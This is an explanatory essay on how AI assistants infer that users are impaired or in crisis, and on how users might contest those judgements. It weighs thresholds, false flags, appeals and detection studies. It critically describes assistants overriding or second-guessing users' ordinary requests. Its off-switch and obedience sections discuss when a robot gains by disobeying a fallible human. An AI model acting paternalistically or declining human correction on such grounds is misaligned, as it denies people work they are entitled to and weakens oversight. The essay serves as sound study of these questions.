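# Challenging an AI assistant's judgement about a user's state of mind

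## What an assistant infers about its user, and what it means to contest it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude may conclude from a few lines of text that a user is impaired, in crisis, manipulated or not thinking clearly. Such a conclusion is called an adverse inference, and examples include judging that a user is drunk, manic, suicidal or under a swindler's influence. The companies act on adverse inferences, sometimes by softening the assistant's tone and sometimes by contacting the police. Some of the inferences are wrong, and the user may want the result changed.

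A dispute about a user's state of mind can start small. In an invented example, a nurse writes to an assistant at five in the morning. She says she has not slept for two nights, has decided to leave the hospital and buy her cousin's bakery, and wants help with a resignation letter. The assistant replies that so little sleep may be clouding her thinking, and suggests that she rest and talk to someone before she sends anything. The nurse disagrees. She replies that she has worked on the plan for a year, and that she is awake because she had two night shifts with a sick child at home in between.

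The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user feels "incredible" after two sleepless nights, senses universal truths drawing near and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. In the reply OpenAI approved, the assistant tells the user that they "might be making a big decision impulsively", recommends rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one, and lists no flights. In the reply OpenAI rejected, the assistant cheers the user on and lists flights. The example doesn't include a reply in which the assistant expresses concern and also lists flights.

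The nurse's story is much more ordinary than the Iceland traveller's, but both messages describe two nights without sleep and a large decision that seems sudden, the features most likely to attract attention.

### What the system concludes, and which part of it

An acute crisis is an imminent danger to someone's life. OpenAI wanted its models to infer one even when the user does not mention suicide. In one of its examples, a person who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. A person in psychosis loses touch with reality, and a person in mania has abnormal energy and confidence, and often sleeps little. OpenAI's example of a delusion is a user who believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts.

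Intoxication wears off in hours. Manipulation by others leaves the user's reasoning intact but supplies it with false information, as when a fraudster persuades someone that their bank account is under attack. A person who is well, sober and under nobody's influence can also reason poorly. Anthropic tries to distinguish such poor reasoning from illness. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions that one of its models receives before every conversation, tells Claude to share its concerns openly if someone shows signs of mania or psychosis, and adds that "reasonable disagreements" with Claude do not count as detachment from reality.

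The kinds matter to anyone disputing the conclusion, because different facts would settle each. The user knows best whether they intend to die. Waiting a few hours will usually settle whether they are drunk. A suspicion of fraud depends on facts about a third party whom the assistant cannot question, but both sides can examine a bad argument. "You may not be thinking clearly" covers nearly all of these, so the nurse cannot tell whether to answer a worry about mania or tiredness, or doubts about bakeries.

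A user may not know what made an inference about her state of mind. The chat model itself can make it, following its training and instructions. A separate classifier can also make it. In December 2025, Anthropic described its own classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm. The classifier's signal is a flag, which is a mark on a message, conversation or account. Human reviewers can make the inference too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a small team, trained on the company's usage policies, that reads conversations in which the system has detected a user planning to harm others.

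A system can also flag a conversation without judging that the user is at risk. Anthropic designed its classifier to detect fictional scenes centred on suicide, and its suicide and self-harm protocol extends detection to people asking how to help someone else. A novelist who sees the crisis banner and protests that she is not suicidal may be contesting a judgement the system never made. In other cases, the evidence is hard to find. OpenAI, describing its work on recognising danger that emerges over time, has written that signs of risk can be scattered across messages or buried in ordinary talk. A user would have to identify those signs before she could contest how the system interpreted them.

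None of this amounts to diagnosis, and Anthropic explicitly instructs Claude that it cannot diagnose anyone. That restraint is sensible, but it also means that a chatbot's concern usually comes without the clinician's name, the entry in a file and the possibility of a second opinion that come with a diagnosis.

### From a changed tone to the police

What follows from an adverse inference varies enormously. In rough order of severity, the responses are these:

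1. A changed tone. The assistant becomes gentler and stops matching the user's excitement. The user may never learn that an inference lay behind it.
2. A question. The reply that OpenAI approved for the newscaster case asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. Anthropic, by contrast, tells Claude not to put safety-assessment questions to someone who may be in crisis, and to state its concern directly.
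3. A crisis-line referral. In Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company explains that users can dismiss its banner of helplines and that ignoring the resources has no consequences for an account.
4. A switch of model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company re-routes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.
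5. Restricted features. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Anthropic wants Claude to withhold specific numbers on diet and exercise everywhere else in that conversation, including where the user asks for them in order to set healthier goals.
6. An alert to a relative. OpenAI sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers through parental controls, and has worked on letting users choose a person to notify if they may need support.
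7. A ban. OpenAI authorises its reviewers to close the accounts of people who plan to harm others.
8. A police referral. In August 2025 OpenAI reserved this for imminent threats of serious physical harm to others, and was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

Escalation means passing a concern to someone outside the conversation, such as a reviewer, a relative, a crisis service or the police. It limits what a successful challenge can achieve. The nurse can open a new chat tomorrow and get her letter, but if the system had messaged her mother, a later correction could not undo that disclosure.

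No single policy on error suits every response to a user's apparent state of mind. Anthropic writes that it would rather show its support banner to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. This is easy to defend for a banner that disappears with a click, but it would be a poor reason for sending officers to someone's home.

### Whose approval counts

One reason for an assistant to judge its user's state of mind, instead of just doing as she asks, is the way companies train it. Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding appropriate answers, and it decides what is appropriate using both feedback from real people and its own idea of Claude's character. Claude therefore learns what people want partly from their approval, which is sometimes a poor guide. People like flattery, and a model that learns from what they like can become sycophantic, telling them what they want to hear and dropping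 correct positions under pressure.

It would be useful for an assistant to learn from a person's endorsements, meaning their considered approval of their own choices, beliefs or values. But considered and unconsidered approval look much alike in text, and a person's endorsements also conflict. Someone may have resolved last month never to lend money to their brother again, and tonight want help wiring him two thousand pounds. An assistant serving this person has to rely on one of the two. Obeying the latest message doesn't avoid that choice, because it means giving priority to the more recent endorsement.

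Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants Claude to have, lists users' immediate requests, deeper goals, unstated standards, right to make decisions about their own lives, and long-term well-being as things for the model to weigh. It describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, a programmer who wants working code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it.

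Asking what a user would endorse on reflection is an attractive test with an obvious weakness, because the person who has reflected is not in the conversation. The system has to imagine a rested, well-informed version of the user, and it can very easily imagine that person agreeing with it. This can lead to paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. In its constitution, Anthropic warns Claude against imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals, and counts paternalism and moralising among the things people find disrespectful.

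Examples in OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* show how much an assistant's response can depend on what it infers about the user's state of mind. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the assistant is to answer that "only you can decide what's right for you". In another example, a user asks for flights to Iceland, and the assistant is to recommend rest and a mental-health professional. Leaving a partner is surely the larger decision, but the assistant has inferred mania in the user who wants flights, so it no longer treats that user's own word as sufficient.

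An assistant can wrongly doubt a user by treating a sound endorsement as distorted, which can humiliate a competent adult or expose her private life. It can also wrongly trust a user by treating a distorted endorsement as sound, and so contribute to someone's ruin or death. No setting eliminates both errors. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations. The people wrongly flagged have the most reason to want a way to contest the assistant's judgement.

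### What a user can do, and what there is to dispute

An AI system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge its decisions and have them changed. Explaining what the system concluded and why is not enough. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), a review of the frameworks for contestable AI, stresses that people also need a channel for getting a decision corrected. But a decision is hard to contest without an explanation. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021) recounts how seven Houston teachers and their union fought the use of an algorithm's performance scores to end their contracts. The company behind the algorithm treated its formulas as trade secrets, and the teachers successfully argued that they could not meaningfully challenge the scores without seeing how they were calculated.

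The nurse has made an objection, which is a challenge made to the assistant itself within the conversation. An objection is easy to make and gets an instant answer. But the system that drew the inference also decides whether to change it, and companies have good reasons for not wanting it to give way too easily. Common Sense Media (2026), which tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers, counted it as a strength that in a crisis Claude "holds firm even when users push back". That is surely right for a suicidal fifteen-year-old, but an adult whom the system has misread would meet the same firmness and might find it maddening.

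A user may also direct an objection at the wrong system. Anthropic uses a separate detection system, not Claude, to show the crisis banner, so persuading Claude may not affect what triggers it. The user also won't always learn what prompted the concern. When mental-health concerns emerge in a conversation, Anthropic tells Claude to raise them kindly and to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation". This may be therapeutically sound, but it leaves the user to guess the grounds for the conclusion she is contesting.

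An appeal is a formal request to reconsider a decision, made to someone with the power to reverse it. In human review, a person examines a flag, which can happen before any action is taken or after an appeal. Each can happen without the other. A reviewer may read a conversation before a ban without the user ever having a say, and a company could let software decide its appeals. Clicking a thumbs-down button is neither, because it registers a complaint without asking anyone for a ruling.

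People who challenge an adverse inference may be disputing quite different things:

1. The evidence. The nurse was awake, but she was at work. In other cases the alarming paragraph came from a novel, or a flatmate typed it.
2. The inference. The facts are right and the conclusion does not follow from them. Plenty of tired people make good decisions.
3. The response. Even if she is too tired to judge, the assistant could have drafted the letter and suggested that she send it on Monday.
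4. The right to make the inference at all. She asked for help with a letter, and nobody invited the software to assess her mind.

Pursuit raises much the same questions about algorithms in general: whether people may contest the data, a decision that the algorithm reached exactly as programmed, or the use of the algorithm at all. People have contested an algorithm's use in practice. In 2020 Ofqual, the exam regulator, used an algorithm to set British pupils' final grades and gave them no way to appeal. After protests, Ofqual backed down and accepted teachers' assessments. The assistant's response needs to be considered separately here because the same inference can lead to anything from a kind word to a visit to the user's home.

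### The circularity problem

Suppose a shop refuses a refund because it says the thirty-day limit has passed, and the customer produces a receipt dated three weeks ago. The shop may suspect a forgery, but the dispute doesn't depend on the customer's state of mind. The receipt would be equally good evidence if the customer were drunk, grieving or delusional.

The nurse, by contrast, has to defend herself with the same reasoning that the assistant has called unreliable. This is the circularity problem. If she argues well, she may be rationalising. If she gets angry, she may look agitated, and if she gives up, the doubt stands. Doubting her reasoning also differs from accusing her of lying, because a liar knows the truth and could tell it, while a person in a manic episode may sincerely report feeling better than ever.

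A little probability makes the difficulty more exact. A defence should move the system's estimate according to how much likelier a sound person is to offer it than an impaired one:

odds of soundness after the defence = odds before × (chance that a sound user would offer it ÷ chance that an impaired user would offer it)

If nine in ten people with mania would insist that they were thinking clearly, and nine in ten well people would too, the ratio between the two rates is one and the insistence is not evidence either way. A system that treats the denial as a further symptom is therefore mistaken, unless impaired people deny impairment more often than well people do. Some defences have a ratio far above one, because well people can offer them much more often than impaired people can. For example, a person whose scheme began on Tuesday night could rarely produce a hospital rota or a business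 plan dated last winter.

Of the four disputes, the problem is therefore worst for the one about the inference itself. Evidence can often come from outside the user's head, as the rota does. A complaint about the response can be valid even if the system's inference was right, since someone who really was manic can still correctly say that a call to their employer was out of proportion. Whether a company should make such inferences at all does not depend on any one user's state of mind, and a stranger could raise that question on the nurse's behalf.

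Anthropic's line about reasonable disagreements is a partial safeguard against Claude treating dissent as a symptom, but Claude still decides which disagreements are reasonable, and that is the point in dispute. Shifting the burden of proof may be a stronger remedy. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues, about automated decisions in general, that this burden belongs on the system's operator rather than on the person who contests the decision. The argument seems stronger still for judgements about a mind, because almost anything the nurse offers to prove that she is thinking clearly is open to the original doubt. If the company had to prove that she was not, it would need stronger evidence than her two sleepless nights and the bakery.

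## The cost of wrongly doubting and of wrongly trusting a user

How much evidence a company needs that the nurse is impaired depends on how it plans to respond. Each response has its own action threshold, the probability of impairment above which that response does more good than harm.

Let *p* be the probability that the user is impaired, *D* the cost of wrongly doubting her and *T* the cost of wrongly trusting her. Responding is a mistake only if she is well, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Doing nothing is a mistake only if she is impaired, so its expected cost is p × T. Responding is therefore better when p × T is larger than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

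p > D / (D + T)

The threshold for doubting a user depends only on how bad wrongly trusting them is compared with wrongly doubting them. If wrongly trusting is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

The formula comes from medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it when no further test is available. They compared the net benefit of treating a sick patient (T) with the net harm of treating a healthy one (D). T covers only the difference that the response would make, so it isn't always much larger than D, even though a death is vastly worse than an unwanted message. When the response is a helpline number, T includes only the deaths that giving the number would prevent, which may be few.

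Suppose, on an invented scale, that giving a helpline number does 20 units of good for someone in crisis and 1 unit of harm to someone who is fine. A police visit does 500 units of good for someone in danger, after subtracting the fright it causes, and 500 units of harm to someone who is not. The visit does 25 times as much good as the helpline number when it is needed, but it is justified only if the probability of danger is above 50%, whereas giving the number is justified if the probability of a crisis is above about 5%. Courts reason similarly when they require stronger proof for graver consequences.

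Someone has to choose the values of D and T. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's preferences in their formula, so a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice the weight gets twice the threshold. The nurse has no say in the values of D and T. A death after a missed crisis may bring the company a lawsuit and bad publicity, while insulting a nurse does it very little harm. A company that counts only its own losses will probably set its thresholds too low.

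An assistant can also look for more information before it acts. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test first in between. An assistant's equivalent of a test might be a request for human review, or a question to the user if some answer would change what happens next.

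### One million users

The figures in this example are assumed, and real detectors may be more or less accurate. A company screens one million users for an impairment with a base rate of 0.15%, so 1,500 users are impaired and 998,500 are not. The detector flags 90% of the impaired users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity).

This detector correctly flags 1,350 impaired users and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 9,985 users, or 1% of the 998,500 who are well. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users are impaired, so the positive predictive value is about 12%.

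A detector that is right about 99% of users is thus wrong about 88% of the users it flags, because well users far outnumber unwell ones. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a blog post on testing errors and online age checks, illustrates this with a COVID test that gives a positive result to 5% of uninfected people. In 2010, before the disease had emerged, the test would still have been positive for about 5% of people, all of them uninfected.

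A probability of 12% is above the 5% threshold but below the 50% one. On the invented scale, showing a helpline number to everyone flagged would do 27,000 units of good and about 10,000 of harm. Sending the police to all of them would do 675,000 units of good and about five million of harm. A human reviewer who kept every correct flag and rejected nine in ten of the wrong ones would raise the positive predictive value to about 57%, though a real reviewer would probably miss some correct ones.

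### What an appeal adds

Suppose that 30% of correctly flagged users and 40% of wrongly flagged users object. That makes 405 impaired objectors and 3,994 well ones, so the probability of impairment among objectors is about 9%. Among all flagged users it was 12%, so a denial changes the probability only slightly.

Independent evidence, such as the nurse's rota, says much more. Suppose that 10% of the impaired objectors and 60% of the well ones can supply some. The flagged users then divide as follows:

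| Group | Impaired | Well | Probability of impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged users | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Those who do not object | 945 | 5,991 | 14% |
| Those who object | 405 | 3,994 | 9% |
| Objectors with independent evidence | about 41 | about 2,396 | 2% |
| Objectors without it | about 364 | about 1,598 | 19% |

The appeal works very well for users who have evidence, but it leaves those without it worse off. A user who objects without evidence has a 19% probability of impairment, compared with 14% for a user who never objected. If a response has a T five times its D, its threshold is about 17%, so the company would act against the user who objected and not the one who stayed silent, even though more than four in five users who object without evidence are well. A well-advised user without evidence would therefore not object.

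Some users may be unable to prove their story because they live alone, work for cash or have no doctor. Others could prove it only by involving an employer or a violent partner. Educated Guesswork describes a similar problem with age checks that require identity documents, since around 9% of American adults have no valid driving licence. The post counts these adults as wrongly rejected, even though they arguably never took the test, because the check was meant to admit adults. It also warns that two checks may wrongly reject the same people. Somebody sleeping rough may write the sort of four-in-the-morning message that sets off a detector, and is also unlikely to have a work rota to offer as proof.

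A company could adopt a rule that an appeal may lower its estimate that a user is impaired but never raise it. On these assumptions the 19% is correct, so the company would be ignoring an accurate estimate, but that seems worth accepting so that people can appeal safely. Lacking proof also raises the estimate less if the company accounts for how rare proof is. Suppose it accepts only a doctor's letter, which 1% of impaired objectors and 6% of well ones can produce. The letter is as convincing as the earlier evidence, but lacking one barely raises the probability of impairment, which stays below 10%.

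The assistant can also get evidence by waiting. If it is worried that the nurse is tired or has been drinking, it can ask her again the next afternoon. This doesn't help if she needs the letter tonight, and mania can outlast a night's sleep, but it is fairer than asking her for documents at five in the morning.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula treats each conversation separately, but users learn from what happens to them and to others. If people hear that a frank message can lead to a police visit, some will stop writing frank messages, and people in danger have the most reason to stop. If a third of the 1,500 impaired users began to hide their condition, the detector would catch about 900 of the 1,500 instead of 1,350, and almost all of the 9,985 false flags would remain. A response that seems worthwhile in each case can therefore leave more people in danger undetected.

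Wrongly doubting someone also damages her standing as a person others believe about her own life. If the nurse explains the night shifts and the assistant gently suggests rest again, it has treated her explanation as something to manage rather than as information. She may shrug this off once, but that is harder if a stored flag affects later conversations, or if she is already used to doctors or relatives not believing her.

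The harm from a police visit varies widely, so an average understates the worst cases. A visit may end in a short talk on the doorstep, but it may also end in forced entry, a night in hospital against the person's will or a shooting. The risks also differ between people, so a D that is about right for most users can be far too low for someone the police have hurt before.

A death after a missed crisis is irreversible. Some people will object to weighing it against any number of annoyances, and would want the assistant to give a harmless response even when the chance of a crisis is almost zero. This is practical for a helpline number, because the company can put it in a menu that every user sees, and showing it there requires no judgement about anyone's state of mind.

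The number of users wrongly flagged over repeated tests also depends on the kind of error. Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors from deterministic ones, which tend to recur when the same person takes the test again. Suppose the detector runs every week for a year and wrongly flags 1% of well users each time. If the errors are random, about 41% of well users will receive at least one false flag during the year. If they are deterministic, the same 1% will be flagged every week. The nurse, who works nights and writes at dawn, would probably be among them. If so, she could not use a second run of the same detector to challenge the flag, because it would repeat the mistake.

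### Evidence about the thinker

Philosophers have studied the nurse's predicament through the example of a pilot. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article "Higher-Order Evidence" begins with Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She works it out from her gauges and maps, and correctly concludes that she does. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while the sufferer still feels clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

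The altitude is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well Aisha is reasoning rather than about the fuel. Many philosophers think it should still make her less confident about the fuel, since flying out over the Pacific would be reckless. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) has an example closer to the nurse's, in which a medical resident diagnoses a patient, learns that he himself has been awake for 36 hours, and becomes less confident in the diagnosis until he can recheck it. The nurse's two sleepless nights likewise give her a reason to recheck her thinking about the resignation letter, but they don't show that the bakery is a bad idea.

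Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* states a principle called Independence. When someone disagrees with you and you are deciding whether to change your mind, you should not assess their opinion using the reasoning behind your own view of the disputed question. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* extends the idea to cases involving drugs, bias and lack of oxygen. Aisha therefore can't check her judgement by arguing that she has enough fuel, that she concluded she has enough, and that the altitude therefore hasn't affected her. That argument begs the question even though its first premise is true.

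She should instead judge herself as she would a measuring instrument, by how often she is right under such conditions. In another of Christensen's examples, Alicia is 99% confident of her answer to a logic puzzle. She then learns that somebody has slipped her a drug she has taken before. When she feels sure of an answer to such a puzzle on this drug, she is wrong 30% of the time. Her confidence should fall to about 70%, even though her reasoning was faultless.

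Independence still allows people to use facts about their reasoning. Christensen describes a diner who works out a restaurant bill on paper, checks it several times with a reliable calculator and then meets a friend with a different total. The diner can point to the checking without assuming that the answer was correct. Similarly, the nurse can say that she made the plan long before the two bad nights and, if it's true, that an accountant has been through the figures, but she can't argue that she must be thinking clearly because buying the bakery is sensible.

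The doubt also applies only to the person whose judgement may be impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Aisha's altitude gives no reason for doubt to someone reading the same dials and charts on the ground. Similarly, a rested reviewer could read the nurse's business plan and judge it on its merits. The circularity problem is therefore much more serious for the nurse than for the person who hears her appeal, provided that this person considers what she wrote as well as who wrote it.

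The assistant, too, needs independent grounds for trusting its inference. If it infers that the nurse is manic and then discounts her disagreement because she is manic, it is relying on the reasoning in dispute. Its record on similar users, which is 12% in the worked example, is an obvious independent ground.

The philosophers Christensen and Vavova distinguish two versions of the principle. The first requires people to revise their beliefs unless they have good independent reason to trust themselves. The second requires them to revise their beliefs only insofar as they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Both philosophers argue that the first version leads to scepticism, since hardly anybody can establish their own reliability after setting so much of their thinking aside. Christensen also finds it plausible that people have a default entitlement to trust their own thinking,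 which evidence can override. An appeal procedure built on the second version would leave the burden of proof with the company.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that Independence makes people throw away evidence. Aisha's gauges, for example, still show enough fuel, whatever her altitude. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues that letting doubts about one's own reasoning defeat a belief creates a puzzle for any theory of justification. If such a doubt can override the rule that one should believe what the evidence supports, a further doubt can presumably override the overriding rule, and it is hard to say where this stops. Lasonen-Aarnio would have Aisha stay confident about the fuel while suspecting that her evidence doesn't support that confidence. This takes all of her evidence into account, but it is a strange state of mind for a pilot.

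*Radical Externalism*, an article about what justifies a belief, gives the example of Charles, a student who reliably notices classism. He reports several incidents to the Warden of his college, who laughs, says that nobody meant any harm and calls him overly sensitive. If Charles sets aside his own reading of the incidents, he has little left except the Warden's word, and he will give up true beliefs. The same could happen to a user whom an assistant calls paranoid about her husband.

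The second version of Independence offers Charles some protection, because the Warden's say-so is not much of an independent reason. But if the Warden were usually right about such things, Charles would have to back down under the principle, even though he was right about the incidents. Following Independence will sometimes lead people of sound mind to give up well-founded beliefs, so the company needs a way to discover when its own system, rather than the user, was unreliable.

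### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

Computer scientists have asked when a machine should let a fallible human overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is meant to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth zero. The robot has only a probability distribution over the action's value to the human, which may be positive or negative.

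The first theorem assumes a perfectly rational human who stops the robot if and only if the action would be harmful. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, while waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

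Waiting is worth less if the human makes mistakes, and the robot should wait only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. In this small example, a human who chooses wrongly 30% of the time lowers the value of waiting to 3, which is still higher than the value of acting. At an error rate of 40%, the two are equal. If the robot were 90% sure that its action was good, it should stop waiting once the human's error rate passed 10%.

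Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model of human error, in which people are more likely to go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, their second theorem gives its incentive to wait as:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here σ² is the variance of the robot's estimate, E[π′] measures how strongly the human's choices respond to the action's true value, |μ| is the size of the value the robot expects, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is best when Δ is positive. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and also as the human's choices become close to random. A robot that is completely certain should wait only for a perfectly rational human. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

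When an assistant infers that its user is in a poor state of mind, it lowers its estimate of her rationality and usually forms a confident view of what would be good for her, such as rest. Both changes give it less reason to defer to her, as if she were a toddler. If the inference is wrong, she loses influence over the assistant when it most needs correcting. But an assistant can also have too little confidence in its own judgement. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot too uncertain about what people want will keep handing decisions back to them and will be too inefficient to be useful.

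*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer relationship, in which a human gives a series of orders. The robot doesn't know her preferences, so it infers them from the orders and decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model, which acts on its best estimate of her preferences, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the gain comes more slowly because erratic orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

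These results favour a paternalistic assistant only if the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models. When the model left out some features of the world that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

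The term "missing features" describes the assistant's error with the nurse very well. The assistant knows about the sleepless nights but not about the sick child or the year of planning. If nothing in its model could make resigning reasonable, it will take a reasonable request for a mistake, however carefully it calculates.

A wrong estimate of how rational the human is can also mislead the ideal robot. A simpler robot avoids this problem by picking the preferences that make her orders most probable, because its actions then don't depend on its estimate of her rationality. It also trusts her at the start, following her first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues use this to test the robot's model. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have chosen to follow each one if it had seen only that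 order. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

A company could run a similar check by counting how often users' explanations turn out to be true after its system has doubted them. If this happens often, it should trust the system less. Such a check can't settle which of a person's wishes should count. In both models, the human has a single, stable set of preferences, which her choices reflect more or less accurately. But someone who is manic may sincerely want something tonight that she will not want in a month, and the mathematics treats the question of which wish should count as already answered.

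*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot that aims to preserve people's ability to reach their own goals. Because the robot allows for human error, it has a reason to ask for confirmation before carrying out a command. It also has a reason to make binding commitments about its responses, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The nurse would benefit from both. The assistant could ask once whether she is sure and then write the letter. If she knew beforehand that the assistant would never pass this kind of doubt on to her employer, she could argue with the assistant freely.

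## How well language models detect crisis, psychosis, intoxication and manipulation

The detector in the worked example was assumed to catch 90% of impaired users and clear 99% of the others. In one small test, a real system came close to those figures at recognising talk of suicide or self-harm. For the other inferences, researchers have often measured something slightly different, such as whether the assistant gave a suitable reply.

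Researchers measure accuracy against a ground truth, meaning the answer they count as correct. For an online message, this is usually the opinion of people who have read the same message. If those readers disagree with each other, a model's agreement with them means less, so researchers also report how well the readers agree. A common measure is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

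Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose two clinicians each see a crisis in 10% of messages, and they agree on 90% of messages. They would agree on 82% by chance, so their kappa is only 0.44.

### Suicide risk

Many researchers use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which grades suicidal thoughts by how close they come to action:

1. A wish to be dead.
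2. Thoughts of killing oneself, without a method.
3. Thoughts that include a method, without any intention to act.
4. Some intention to act, without a specific plan.
5. A specific plan and the intention to carry it out.

A model that reads a single post can't ask the questions a clinician would use to place someone on the scale, so it has to rely on whatever the writer happened to mention.

For *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), mental-health professionals labelled Reddit posts for several kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence. To match their labels exactly, a model had to identify every crisis in a post and classify each as past or ongoing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each did this for 82% of the 600 test posts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78%. A majority vote of the three matched the labels for 84.5%.

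These scores probably overstate how well the models perform. More than two-thirds of the test posts described a crisis, whereas hardly any ordinary chats do. A psychologist also rechecked only the 131 posts on which GPT and Claude had disagreed with the human label, which could raise the two models' scores but not lower them.

One writer described panic attacks about taking pills and said they had moved back in with their parents for fear of harming themselves. GPT-5 and Claude both labelled this as past self-harm, but the clinicians saw no crisis. Another writer hoped to die in their sleep. The clinicians called this passive suicidal thinking, GPT-5 called it active, and Claude chose both labels. A company might reasonably treat only active thoughts as an emergency, so this kind of error could lead it to call the police when it would otherwise have given the user a helpline number.

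Definitions of passive and active suicidal ideation also differ. Byun and colleagues count the first three Columbia levels as passive, but the scale defines the second level and above as active. A user who learns that a system flagged her for "active ideation" would need to know which definition it used.

Trained readers can agree well when they label suicidal posts. In *CRADLE Bench*, the clinicians' kappa for suicidal thoughts reached 0.81 in the second practice round. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) reports 0.82 for 1,200 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. The *CRADLE Bench* clinicians agreed less about "no crisis", the label a user would want if an assistant wrongly doubted their state of mind. Kappa for that label was 0.46 in the second round and 0.73 in the third.

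Faint signs are harder for models to judge than obvious ones. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that models had more difficulty with milder suicidal thoughts than with high-risk ones. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), four counsellors and a small, now dated model assessed 100 chats from a German crisis service for young people, using a nurses' checklist of risk factors. The model did little better than chance at identifying the moderate cases.

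Instructions made a large difference in that study. With no examples in the prompt, the model found 6% of the very high-risk cases. With a few examples it found 31%, but its specificity fell from 100% to 92%. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, with a prompt written by a licensed clinician. The prompt told the models to separate passive from active thoughts, and to consider whether the person had the means to act or was writing about somebody else. The paper concludes that such clinical framing closes the gap left by ordinary moderation flags. A company therefore can't assume that a study's accuracy figure will hold for the same model with different instructions.

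These researchers all compared a model's reading of a text with a human reading of the same text. Lho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, used a more independent ground truth. Psychiatric patients at a hospital in Seoul completed unfinished sentences about themselves and their relationships, and separately answered a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts in the past week. GPT-4o read the sentences about the self and judged which of 882 patients were at high risk. It classified 73% of them correctly, compared with the 53% it would have got right by labelling every patient low risk.

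GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. But they can only use what the sentences contain, and some people who think about suicide don't reveal it. Patients can also hide things when they fill in the questionnaire, and its designers never validated a cut-off for high risk.

The best evidence from real chats comes from a company with an interest in the result. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the software's conclusions, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model acting as a judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%. With only six cases, however, the true sensitivity could be as low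 as 54%.

Stamatis and colleagues also used the judge to search 20,000 conversations for cases that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. Clinicians confirmed 80 of the cases it flagged and rejected 264. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had already offered crisis resources, even though the classifier had not detected a crisis.

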